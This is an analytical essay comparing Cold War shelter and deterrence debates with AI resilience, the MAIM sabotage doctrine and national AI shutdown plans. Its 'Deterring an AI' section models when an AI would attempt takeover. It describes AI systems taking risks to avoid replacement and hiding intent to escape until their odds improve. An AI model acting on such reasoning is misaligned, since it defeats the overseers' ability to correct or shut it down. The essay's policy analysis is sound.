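A building code that requires shelters has political advantages over a yearly appropriation. The cost is included in the price of each new building, so legislators don't have to approve it again after a crisis has passed. Coverage grows with new construction, even when the public isn't paying attention. And if every new building has a shelter, fewer people have to decide whether to let their neighbors in. Switzerland was also neutral and had no nuclear weapons, so its shelters didn't compete with a nuclear deterrent for money, and rivals had little reason to mistake them for preparations to attack.

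A weaker version of this idea appeared in the American shelter bill of 1963, which would have required shelters in suitable new federal buildings. For AI, the closest parallel may be requiring clean-air equipment in new schools and offices. But codes that apply only to new construction take decades to cover most of a country's people, and forecasts often place dangerous AI capabilities much sooner than that.

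### What outlasted the war threat

The parts of American civil defense that lasted were the ones people could use in peacetime. From about 1970, officials who could no longer get money for shelters offered to help towns prepare for floods and storms as well as nuclear attack. States and cities liked this "dual-use" policy because they wanted help with the disasters they actually faced. In 1979 Carter merged civil defense with other emergency programs to create FEMA, and two years later Congress explicitly allowed civil defense funds to pay for peacetime disaster preparations. By 1984 FEMA was planning around needs common to hurricanes, chemical spills and nuclear attacks, such as warnings, communications, evacuation and medical care.

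Blanchard regards much of this as a loss. Many local directors became interested only in natural disasters, and the federal government did little to check that its money also paid for protection against an attack. The White House budget office also objected, arguing that states and cities should handle peacetime disasters. For fiscal 1977 it tried to cut the program by about half, and it restricted federal aid to preparations for war.

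The popularity and the drift are likely to recur with AI. Disease surveillance and hospital backup systems are useful every year, so people will defend them when interest in AI catastrophes fades. A warehouse of respirators for an engineered pandemic is more like the biscuits stored in basement fallout shelters. It has no visible benefit until the emergency comes, and someone has to keep paying to replace expired stock.

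## The Cold War dispute over defenses and deterrence

Strategists argued for three decades over whether protecting people from nuclear attack would make war more or less likely. Congress never paid for enough shelters to change the nuclear balance, so nobody found out how a large program would have affected it. Much of the argument was about fears and motives that nobody could measure, but some of its steps can be checked against the Pentagon's 1960s estimates of deaths and costs.

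### How protection could bring on a war

Critics of defenses argued that a protected country has less to lose by striking first, so its rival builds more weapons or, in a crisis, fires early. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the temptation to fire early in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling concluded that schemes to prevent surprise attack should protect weapons before people, because a country whose missiles would survive an attack can wait to see whether one is coming.

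A government that cared only about its own citizens' lives would strike first if

*p* > *R*/*S*

where *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to attack, *R* is the number of citizens who would die in the enemy's retaliation, and *S* is the number who would die if the enemy struck first. Robert McNamara gave President Johnson estimates of *R* and *S* for 1976 in the Secretary of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a memo he wrote to oppose a missile defense called Nike-X. The light version would have given 25 cities extra protection and the heavy version 50. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

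| | US deaths if the Soviets strike first (*S*) | US deaths if the US strikes first (*R*) | How sure of an attack the US must be before striking first saves American lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new defenses | 100 million | 80 million | 80% |
| Light defense, no Soviet response | 15 million | 15 million | Never worthwhile |
| Heavy defense, no Soviet response | 10 million | 5 million | 50% |
| Light defense, Soviets add missiles | 90 million | 75 million | 83% |
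| Heavy defense, Soviets add missiles | 75 million | 70 million | 93% |

The heavy defense makes striking first more tempting, at least until the Soviets respond, while the light one removes the temptation. McNamara warned that small changes in the attack could alter these estimates a lot, so the difference may not mean much. The fall in *R* is far larger. If the United States started a war, 80 million Americans would die without new defenses, and 5 million would die with the heavy defense. A president with some other reason for war would have much less to fear, and Soviet leaders would know that.

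### How protection could prevent one

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, agreed that protection would make the United States readier to fight, but thought this was an advantage. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he started from the American promise to defend Western Europe. If the Soviet army invaded, keeping the promise might mean a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, which would then retaliate against American cities. Soviet leaders would believe in such a strike only if the United States could survive the retaliation. Shelters would therefore help deter an invasion.

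Kahn asked Americans how many deaths their country should accept to keep its promise, and the answers generally fell between 10 and 60 million. McNamara's figure of 80 million deaths is above that range, so by Kahn's reasoning the promise was hard to believe. Either missile defense system would have lowered the toll enough to make the promise believable, but only until the Soviets responded and raised the toll back to 70 million or more.

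Kahn and the critics of defenses both thought that defenses would make a country more willing to strike first, but they disagreed about how Soviet leaders would react. American shelters might make those leaders more cautious if they wanted to invade Europe and were looking for an opportunity, but would alarm them if they had no such plans and feared an American attack.

The other argument for defenses, which Kennedy made in 1961, was that they are insurance in case deterrence fails. Kahn thought defenses were worthwhile for this purpose because he expected survivors to rebuild. He estimated that the economy would take about 10 years to recover from a war that killed 20 million Americans and about 50 years to recover from one that killed 80 million. But Eisenhower thought the country would be finished either way.

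The value of shelters and missile defenses depends on how much they raise the chance of war. In *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara estimated that fallout shelters would cut American deaths in a large Soviet attack from 163 million to 120 million. On those figures, shelters would reduce expected deaths unless they made war over 36 percent more likely. A light missile defense would cut deaths only from 100 million to 90 million once the Soviets had responded to it, so an 11 percent rise in the chance of war would cancel its benefit.

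### The damage-limiting studies

The Pentagon used "damage limitation" to mean everything that might reduce the harm of a nuclear attack, including shelters, missile defenses, and missiles that would destroy Soviet missiles before launch. In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, directed studies of how to divide money among these measures. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008) that he had tried to stay out of a Pentagon group on nuclear strategy because it had no method for examining its 18 issues. His boss, Harold Brown, told him to do the study himself.

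The first report, *Damage Limiting* (1964), by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, compared shelters, missile defense, bomber defense and strikes on Soviet missile sites. It estimated how many Americans would survive if 400 Soviet missiles hit cities. The last column below shows each program's extra cost per extra survivor, calculated using the study's population of 210 million.

| Shelter program | Total cost | Americans surviving | Cost per additional survivor |
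|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30% | |
| 70 million fallout shelter spaces | $0.07 billion | 38% | $4 |
| 230 million fallout shelter spaces | $5.8 billion | 52% | $195 |
| Blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas as well | $16.2 billion | 58% | $825 |
| Blast shelters in the 100 largest urban areas as well | $22.4 billion | 60% | $1,480 |

McNamara then ordered a larger study with help from the armed services. The result, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), added interceptor aircraft and antisubmarine forces to the comparison. Kent's team moved money among the six options until an extra dollar would save the same number of people wherever they spent it. The team assumed that Soviet planners would know about the defenses and adjust their attack to kill as many people as possible.

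In one example, the Soviet Union had spent $37 billion on its forces and was retaliating against American cities. The cheapest way to keep 70 percent of Americans alive cost about $28 billion. This consisted of $12.8 billion for missile defense, about $6 billion for offensive missiles, $5.2 billion for fallout shelters, about $3 billion for bomber defense and about $1 billion for antisubmarine forces.

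Fallout shelters were nearly always the first thing to buy. They would save 20 to 30 percent of the population across a wide range of attacks. Missile defense was a poor substitute because fallout can drift hundreds of miles, so a city could lose people to explosions elsewhere even if every missile aimed at it were shot down. McNamara estimated that an early attack on cities would kill 126 million people if $30 billion were spent on other defenses with no new shelters, and 120 million if $5 billion were spent on shelters alone.

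The choice between blast shelters and missile defense was closer. Per dollar, blast shelters would have saved about as many lives as missile defense if 90 percent of people reached them, but fewer if only half did. They also would not have protected factories, and nobody knew whether people could climb out through the rubble. Kent's team chose missile defense, though he writes that the civil defense agency's contractors were not convinced.

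### A race the defender would lose

The studies assumed that the Soviet Union might respond to American defenses by buying more weapons. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount a defender must spend to save lives divided by the amount an attacker must spend to undo that gain. When the ratio is above 1, the attacker can undo the gain for less than the defender spent to achieve it.

McNamara gave an example in which the United States had already spent $20 billion on a balanced program, so that 54 percent of Americans would survive a Soviet first strike on their cities. Another $10 billion would raise this to 62 percent, but the Soviets could cancel the improvement with 250 missiles costing about $6 billion. A further $10 billion would raise it to 68 percent, but 200 more missiles, costing about $5 billion, would cancel that too.

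| Americans surviving | US cost per dollar of Soviet cost | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.7 | McNamara |
| 68% | 2 | McNamara |
| 70% | 0.8 as published, about 2 as revised | Kent |
| 80% | About 4 | McNamara |
| 90% | 1.7 as published, about 6 as revised | Kent |

Kent says the published ratios were revised because they used the official exchange rate for the ruble, which made Soviet missiles look too expensive. This is puzzling, because the September study states that it had already priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had made them. But McNamara's figures fit the revised ratios much better than the published ones, so the revision is probably right even if Kent misremembered the reason.

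The ratio also depended on Soviet choices. In the January study, to keep about 75 percent of Americans alive, the United States would have to spend $0.90 for each extra Soviet dollar if the Soviets put three missiles at each site, and $3 if they put one at each site. In 1966 McNamara showed that the ratio depended on how much damage Soviet leaders thought they needed to threaten. If 22 million American deaths were enough, they could offset each dollar of American missile defense by spending $0.25. If they insisted on 66 million, they would have to spend about $1.67.

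Kent's September study concluded that the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage at reasonable cost. But according to Kent, McNamara said this was a race the country probably would not win and should avoid. He also expected critics to point out that if 70 percent survived, more than 60 million people would still be dead. Instead, he wanted a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nationwide defenses.

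Kent writes that damage limitation disappeared from the Pentagon's stated objectives that year. However, in his memo on the 1966–1970 programs, McNamara still listed it as the second objective, after deterrence, and gave fallout shelters the highest priority within it. The change was probably more gradual than Kent remembered. By the end of 1966, McNamara was advising Johnson not to defend cities against Soviet missiles, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that restricted missile defenses but not shelters.

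McNamara was right about the economics of missile defense, but he overstated the conclusion. He told Johnson that a defense would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense" once the Soviets had responded. By his own estimates, the heavy version would still save 25 million Americans if the Soviets struck first. That is a meaningful reduction in damage, even if it doesn't change either side's ability to deter the other.

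His prediction that a rival would respond has better support, since the United States was already responding to Soviet defenses. In the mid-1960s the Soviets were building a network of missile sites near Tallinn and elsewhere, and American analysts disagreed about whether it was meant to shoot down missiles or bombers. The Pentagon prepared for the worse case, missile defense. It sped up work on a new submarine missile and planned land-based missiles with three warheads each, while war planners assigned 200 warheads to the Tallinn sites. The system turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. A defense can therefore provoke a buildup even if it doesn't work or was never meant to do what the rival fears.

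Defenses can also use up money that a rival would otherwise spend on weapons. McNamara estimated that the Soviets were spending the equivalent of $6 billion to $8 billion a year on defenses against bombers, and he saw some value in keeping American bombers so that the spending would continue. The US Air Force thought about 85 percent of its bombers would get through anyway.

### Whether shelters could have defeated retaliation

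The case against defenses is most alarming if they could protect a country so well that it no longer feared retaliation. McNamara's standard for deterrence can be used to test whether shelters could do this. He wrote in 1966 that the United States could deter a Soviet attack if it could absorb one and still destroy roughly 20 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry. He admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was enough. Two years earlier he had used 25 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry.

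His earlier memo has estimates of what one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed, few shelters | Soviet population killed, fallout shelters for everyone | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 7% | 50% |
| 200 | 19% | 13% | 65% |
| 400 | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| 800 | 39% | 31% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 45% | 36% | 79% |

With 400 warheads, shelters for everyone would cut Soviet deaths from 28 to 21 percent of the population, which is still within McNamara's range. The United States could also deliver many more than 400. McNamara calculated that the missiles already authorized could kill 105 million people, or 44 percent of the population, even after a Soviet first strike. That corresponds to about 1,100 warheads in the table, which would still kill about 35 percent of a fully sheltered population. Fallout shelters therefore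 could not have brought Soviet deaths below McNamara's range, and they would not have reduced industrial losses.

The United States could also have undone the effect of the Soviet shelters cheaply. Getting back from 21 to 28 percent would have taken about 280 more warheads. At $12 million for a reliable Minuteman missile, the figure in Kent's first study, these would have cost about $3.4 billion, compared with an estimated $8.7 billion for the shelters.

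American shelters were a much better bargain, because more Americans lived where fallout would reach them. With few shelters, 200 large Soviet warheads would kill 116 million Americans. If everyone had a fallout shelter, the Soviets would need about 770 warheads to kill as many. Kent's team priced each reliable missile carrying a smaller Soviet warhead at $25 million. At that price, the extra warheads would cost the Soviets about $14 billion, while the shelters would cost $5.2 billion. So although the cost-exchange ratio counted against missile defense, it favored fallout shelters. But 200 warheads would still kill 35 percent of a sheltered American population and destroy half of American industry. That meets McNamara's standard, so no president could have relied on shelters to make a first strike safe.

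McNamara thought a heavy missile defense system could cut American deaths to 5 or 10 million if the Soviets did nothing to counter it, so critics of defenses were right to worry about missile defense much more than about fallout shelters.

Missile defense also worked much better against weaker opponents. McNamara estimated that a $3.3 billion defense could prevent nearly all American deaths from a Chinese attack with 25 missiles, which would otherwise kill 4 percent of the population. Unlike the Soviet Union, China could not easily afford to build enough weapons to overcome the defense. The insurance argument is therefore strongest for small attacks and accidental launches.

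In 1984, after President Reagan had proposed a vast missile defense, the political scientist Charles Glaser published *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*. He argued that the two superpowers might be less safe even if perfect defenses made both invulnerable. Neither could count on its defense staying perfect, and a small breakthrough in the other side's weapons would matter a great deal. Both would race to make such a breakthrough or to guard against one. Great powers that no longer feared nuclear war might also fight more conventional wars.

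McNamara's table illustrates Glaser's point about small breakthroughs. The first 100 warheads would destroy half of Soviet industry, while going from 800 to 1,200 would destroy only another 2 percent. Two countries that can each deliver a thousand warheads can therefore ignore most changes in each other's forces. If both had perfect defenses instead, neither could ignore any change. This is a good reason to doubt that missile defense could end the nuclear danger, but it has little bearing on fallout shelters, which would have left tens of millions of people exposed.

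### The alarm over Soviet civil defense

Evacuation could protect far more people than fallout shelters, and in the 1970s some Americans began to fear that the Soviet Union was planning to evacuate its population. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, warned in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 1976 that Soviet civil defense was upsetting the nuclear balance. He argued that if Soviet leaders could save most of their people and the United States could not, they might win a confrontation because they would be more willing to risk war.

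The Soviet civil defense program was large. A deputy defense minister ran it with a permanent staff of more than 100,000, and every citizen had to take some training, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). US intelligence estimated that the country had blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders and for 10 to 20 percent of city dwellers. Copying the program would have cost the United States about $2 billion a year, when it was spending about $140 million on its own.

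The CIA's estimates of Soviet casualties, which include the injured, depended almost entirely on warning time. Without time to evacuate, casualties would be well over 100 million. A few days of preparation could cut them by more than half, and a week or more could reduce them to the low tens of millions. Another estimate put deaths after three days of evacuation below 20 million, or about 8 percent of the population.

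An evacuation could therefore have brought deaths well below McNamara's 20 percent, which shelters could not do. It would not have saved Soviet industry, because factories could not be evacuated. The US arms control agency also found in 1978 that the United States could offset the protection by using extra weapons. American submarines could also wait for weeks before striking, by which time evacuees would be short of food or on their way home. The alarmists were right that civil defense could greatly reduce Soviet deaths, but wrong if they thought this would let the Soviet Union escape ruin.

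The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), a short public study, concluded that Soviet leaders could not be confident of how well their civil defenses would work, and that the civil defense program would not embolden them to run a higher risk of nuclear war. In a later CIA paper with a similar title, *Soviet Civil Defense*, analysts judged that after 35 years of investment Soviet leaders saw the program as credible and as a contribution to their strategic position, but probably had many doubts about carrying it out. A dissent in the paper held that they saw the contribution as marginal at most.

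These are judgments about what secretive men were thinking, but American analysts reached them despite having something to gain by exaggerating the threat. The judgments are reasonable evidence that a big civil defense program doesn't automatically make a government reckless.

The Soviet civil defense program did alarm the United States, as critics of defenses would predict. Some Americans responded by asking for the same protection rather than for more missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* called the gap in protection destabilizing, because the Kremlin might conclude that it could attack and survive. The think tank expected similar levels of protection on both sides to be stabilizing. Equal protection would remove any one-sided advantage, but it doesn't fully answer the critics' objection, because each side would still have less to fear from war than before.

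Even talking about civil defense could send a signal. Before the CIA published its 1978 study of Soviet civil defense, officials wrote in an internal memo, *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense*, that they expected Soviet leaders to wonder why Washington was publicizing the effects of a nuclear attack just as the two countries seemed close to an arms control agreement.

### Standing shelters and emptying cities

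A shelter program changes the balance over years, while an evacuation might change it in three days. Rivals can watch shelters being built and don't have to decide what to do by any particular day. A government that orders an evacuation may only want to protect people, but it would do the same if it were about to attack.

Governments also have a financial reason to choose evacuation, the more alarming measure. Blast shelters for American cities would have cost tens of billions of dollars, while an evacuation plan needs little more than maps, staff and host towns. That is partly why the United States turned to crisis relocation in the 1970s. Another reason, given in President Carter's 1978 directive, was to make it harder for the Soviets to coerce the country in a crisis. The United States wanted to be able to evacuate its cities if the Soviets evacuated theirs.

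Kahn had seen that evacuation could be a bargaining tool. Ordering an evacuation shows that a government is serious, because it is expensive and disruptive. But the evacuation can't last long, because an economy cannot run with its cities empty. *The Effects of Nuclear War* gives the disruption and the danger of provoking an American attack as reasons Soviet leaders might decide against evacuating.

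It is less clear than this suggests that an evacuation would strongly tempt a rival to strike. In the formula for striking first, a Soviet evacuation does not change *R* or *S* for the United States, because the same number of Americans would die with or without it. It only raises *p*, the chance that an attack is coming. On McNamara's figures without new defenses, an American president would have to be 80 percent sure of an attack before striking first could be expected to save American lives, and an evacuation alone might not make a president that sure. Leaders who also saw bombers dispersing and submarines leaving port might be much surer. The formula also assumes that leaders calculate calmly, which would be hard for frightened people with a few hours to decide.

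Permanent shelters can also look threatening, depending on which weapons accompany them. In Kent's typical plans for surviving retaliation, 20 to 30 percent of the damage-limiting budget went to offensive forces, largely missiles aimed at Soviet missile sites. These missiles would limit damage somewhat if the Soviets fired first and held some missiles back, but far more if the United States fired first, while the Soviet silos were full. As McNamara put it, "our damage limiting problem is their assured destruction problem". Soviet planners who saw both the shelters and the missiles had reason to suspect that the United States was planning a first strike, whatever it intended.

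By 1979 the evidence was good enough for OTA to conclude that effective civil defense could drastically reduce deaths and economic damage in the short term, and could speed recovery. But whether particular measures would work was still controversial. *The Effects of Nuclear War* also lists four questions that its authors made no attempt to answer:

- whether a large program would make a big difference or only a marginal one;
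- how different measures would affect peacetime diplomacy and stability in a crisis;
- which measures would be appropriate if war seemed likely within a few years;
- what kind and size of program might be worth its cost.

Kent's studies largely answer the first and last of these for fallout shelters, which were cheap and would have saved tens of millions of people. Stability in a crisis is much harder to study on paper. Neither superpower ever ordered a mass evacuation of its cities during a confrontation, so nobody knows how the other would have reacted.

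## Whether AI resilience would steady or alarm rival states

The Cold War objection to shelters and missile defenses assumed an opponent who would study them and change plans, as Soviet leaders could by adding missiles or firing early. Few of the opponents in an AI catastrophe could respond like that, so the objection applies to some resilience measures but barely to others.

### Four kinds of opponent

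The Cold War argument was about rival states, and other actors may respond to defenses differently. A terrorist group may study a country's defenses, but mostly to find an easier target. An AI company might become careless if defenses are good, but it won't respond to a vaccine stockpile by building weapons. An AI system trying to escape could study defenses very closely, though nobody knows whether the risk of failure would deter it.

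The United States and China have little reason to fear most of each other's pandemic defenses. They restrain each other largely through nuclear weapons, and neither clean air in schools nor a few more hospital beds would make a nuclear war bearable. A vaccine against one particular pathogen could look more suspicious. If a country vaccinated its soldiers against a virus that nobody else had seen, its rivals might think it planned to release the virus. It could reassure them by sharing the vaccine.

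Cyber defenses are closer to the Cold War case, because a country whose power grid can survive a cyberattack has less to fear from retaliation. But these defenses also keep out ordinary criminals, so a rival can't infer much from them. The sharpest dispute is about protecting the data centers where companies train AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence. If the AI obeyed its makers, they might use it to find the other side's nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles. If it didn't, everyone would be in danger. In both cases the other side would sabotage the project rather than let it succeed, and if every state knows this, none will dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)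 and think it already exists.

Sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would start by reading a developer's messages. Insiders or hackers might then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, which the developer could mistake for bad luck because training runs are unpredictable. Open cyberattacks on cooling and power would come next, then missiles, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a hacked cooling system for the start of a war. They also want data centers far from cities, and inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services.

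All of this requires AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage. Burying a data center would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and an insider could still ruin the training. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such fortification unwise as well as impractical, because even a rumor of it could convince a rival that a bid for dominance was coming. They recommend formal understandings against fortifying data centers and cite the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defenses as a precedent.

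### What resilience does to the decision to sabotage

A state that cared only about its own expected losses would sabotage a rival's project if

*q* > *C*/(*sD*)

where *q* is the chance that the project would otherwise end in disaster for that state, *D* is the size of the disaster, *s* is the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *C* is the cost of the retaliation that would follow. Suppose that *D* is 100, *C* is 10 and *s* is 80 percent.

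| What changes | How likely disaster must be before sabotage is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% |
| The developer hardens its project, and *s* falls to 40% | 25% |
| The saboteur prepares for retaliation, and *C* halves | 6.25% |
| The saboteur prepares for what a rival's AI could do, and *D* halves | 25% |
| The saboteur prepares for both | 12.5% |

The Cold War worry that protection makes a country bolder applies to protection against retaliation. Protection against a rival's AI has the opposite effect, because a country that could tolerate the effects of that AI has less reason to attack the rival. A sturdier power grid might provide both kinds of protection and leave the country no more or less likely to attack.

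Hardening a project makes sabotage less attractive in the table, but it could also provoke sabotage. It may raise *q*, since a rival will wonder why a civilian project needs a bunker. It also gives the rival a deadline. A government that put the chance of disaster at 20 percent might prefer to wait for better intelligence, but once digging started, it would know that its best opportunity for sabotage was about to end. Burying a data center takes years, so the rival would be tempted to act throughout that time.

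### Objections to MAIM, and a reply

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals can't see each other's progress well enough. American spies might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, as happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than they expected. A state also can't easily tell whether a rival is spying on its project to monitor it or to steal from it.

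False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose analysts examine 200 projects, 10 of which are real bids for dominance. If they recognize 90 percent of the real bids but mistake 10 percent of the harmless projects for bids, they would flag nine real bids and 19 harmless projects. If a state sabotaged every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent, analysts would flag only about two harmless projects.

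In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence was reliable because a missile launch is unmistakable, everyone can tell where it came from, and the victim can almost certainly strike back. AI progress has no comparable moment, so a country that advances in small steps may never give its rival an obvious occasion to act. Sabotage might also fail, or start a war, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They also describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its AI projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) without agreed limits.

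Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states would spy on and sabotage one another's projects anyway, and that MAIM would at least give them rules. They add that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misleading because MAIM relies on preemption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, rather than on retaliation, so a saboteur doesn't need to know who attacked whom.

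Another objection is that the threat of sabotage is a weak deterrent, because a country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, and so may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful if it slowed a determined rival and steered it away from the most dangerous methods, especially "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They add that a rival that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would have revealed its belligerent intentions.

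They are right that the race would be dangerous with or without MAIM. But by dropping the comparison with retaliation, they weaken the case for leaving data centers exposed, because the 1972 treaty helped to keep the peace by preserving each side's ability to retaliate. It is also hard to treat security as a sign of belligerence when *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that AI companies keep model weights away from terrorists. The same security would also keep out some saboteurs. Protecting the weights is compatible with leaving data centers open to sabotage only if security can stop a terrorist group but not a foreign intelligence service. Many AI companies may have that level of security today, but it would be odd to keep it there deliberately.

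### Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing, so that neither fell decisively behind. Resilience is central to the plan. Part of it would protect AI infrastructure by dispersing, hiding and hardening it. The rest would cover wider society, including power and water systems, disaster recovery, and practice at running services when parts of them have failed. Mazarr calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

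Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace then depended on each side being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM would require both sides to be permanently ready to attack first on ambiguous evidence. He also doubts that either country could carry out such attacks, since neither could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger against missile strikes than against hacking a single training run.

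Both camps can cite Cold War strategists. Schelling, for example, wanted to protect weapons before people. Hardening a data center would steady a rival if the center is like a missile silo, but alarm it if the center is like a missile defense. Which comparison fits depends on what people expect the AI to do. A protected silo calms a rival because its missiles don't have to be fired in a hurry. An AI project that might soon be able to disarm the rival offers no such reassurance, and protecting it better worsens the rival's position. But most data centers support ordinary businesses such as banks and shops, and protecting those centers is no more threatening than protecting a power station.

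Hardening nuclear forces should suit both camps. Wildeford and Delaney think a country could probably protect these forces from AI-assisted attack well enough to keep a second-strike capability, even if it were behind in AI. This would lower *D*, and with it the temptation to sabotage, without protecting any state's bid for dominance. The hardening would be unreliable if a superintelligence could find every submarine, but it would help against less capable AI.

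### How fast superintelligence arrives

The two camps disagree mostly about how fast AI will advance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and a working weapon. No single moment would then be worth starting a war over. The main danger would be a series of separate attacks and accidents, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI that damages infrastructure. Bombing a rival's data centers would prevent few of these, so resilience is the natural response.

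Hendrycks and colleagues expect a more sudden change. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. At that speed, the three-month lead of the best closed models over China's Kimi K3.1 Pro would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and a rival might not accept that gap. Mazarr concedes that his argument would change if a single profound threshold appeared, and that leaders who merely believed in one might act rashly.

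MAIM also fails if progress is too fast. One critic suggested that automated research might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. So MAIM works only if progress is fast enough to make a lead decisive but slow enough for spies to notice. Progress at that speed would also be a problem for Mazarr's plan, because hardening infrastructure and training the public take years.

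Nobody knows the speed, but only part of Mazarr's plan depends on it. Hendrycks and colleagues object to fortifying AI projects, but not to measures like backup generators in hospitals. A government unsure who is right could prepare its society first and wait to fortify the data centers that train its most advanced models until it had some agreement with its rivals.

### Shutdowns that leaders would dare to order

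Resilience could also make prevention more credible if a government needs to shut down its own AI systems. As Gruetzemacher argues, leaders who expect a shutdown to cause mass starvation may hesitate until it is too late.

A leader who wanted to minimize deaths would order a shutdown if the chance that the AI was really out of control exceeded *K*/*L*, where *K* is the number of people the shutdown would kill and *L* is the number it would save if the alarm were real. If *K* is 2 million and *L* is 20 million, the threshold is 10 percent. If stores of food and medicine cut *K* to 200,000, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The lower threshold could matter a lot, because Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone could confirm such an emergency quickly.

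A lower threshold would also mean more false alarms. Each would do less harm, but after two needless blackouts the public might not tolerate a third.

Like Kahn's case for shelters, the argument is that protection makes a threat believable by reducing the harm a state would suffer by carrying it out. Gruetzemacher's version is more convincing because the Soviet Union could offset shelters by adding missiles, whereas no foreign government is trying to make American food stores useless. Carrying out the threat could still become more harmful if hospitals and farms came to depend on AI, or if an AI deliberately made itself indispensable. For now, neglect is the bigger obstacle. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no state has acted on their work.

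### Deterring an AI

Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience would deter AI systems themselves. An AI planning to take over would face more obstacles and a more believable threat of shutdown, so it might decide not to try. Deterrence could apply only to an AI that deliberately works against people, not to an accident among thousands of trading programs.

Suppose an AI sees a failed takeover as worth nothing, and values carrying on as it is at a fraction *c* of the value of a successful takeover. It will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is greater than *c*. Resilience that cuts that chance from 50 to 5 percent will deter an AI whose *c* is 20 percent. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it next month with a model that has other goals might have a *c* of 1 percent, and it would still try. Gruetzemacher notes elsewhere in the paper that systems facing replacement may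 take significant risks. Since AI companies replace their models often, this could be the usual case. A developer might raise *c* by promising to store old models instead of deleting them, though nobody knows whether an AI would care.

Deterrence could also hide the danger. A deterred AI would behave well until its chances of success improved, so people would miss the warning that early, clumsy escape attempts might have given them. It is also hard to decide how much to disclose about defenses, because an AI has to know about them to be deterred, but the details would help it plan around them.

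The claim is plausible for some AI systems, but Gruetzemacher cites no test of it, and a government shouldn't count on it. A manual cutoff at a power station is worth having because it works even against an AI that can't be deterred.

### What a rival would see

A country that suddenly shut down its AI systems could frighten its neighbors. Within a day it might disconnect its networks, start rationing food and put its emergency services on alert. From abroad this would look much like the city evacuations that worried strategists in the 1970s.

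Some shutdown plans would involve acting in other countries. Gruetzemacher points out that no country could contain a widely distributed AI without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. He mentions a high-altitude nuclear explosion as a possible way to knock out electronics. A rival that saw such an explosion without warning would have minutes to decide whether a nuclear war had begun.

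| Measure | What a rival might fear | What could reassure it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air, hospital beds | Almost nothing | Nothing needed |
| Vaccine against one unfamiliar pathogen | A planned biological attack | A share of the vaccine |
| Cyber defenses for power and water | A country less afraid of retaliation | Their obvious use against criminals |
| Better-protected nuclear forces | Little, unless missile defenses come with them | Limits on missile defenses |
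| Hardened or hidden AI projects | A bid for dominance | Inspections |
| A sudden national AI shutdown | Preparations for war | Advance warning and a shared plan |
| Plans to disable AI abroad | An attack | Joint procedures, agreed beforehand |

### The US-China talks

The United States and China now have a way to exchange some of these reassurances. Their presidents agreed to hold AI talks when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials met again shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

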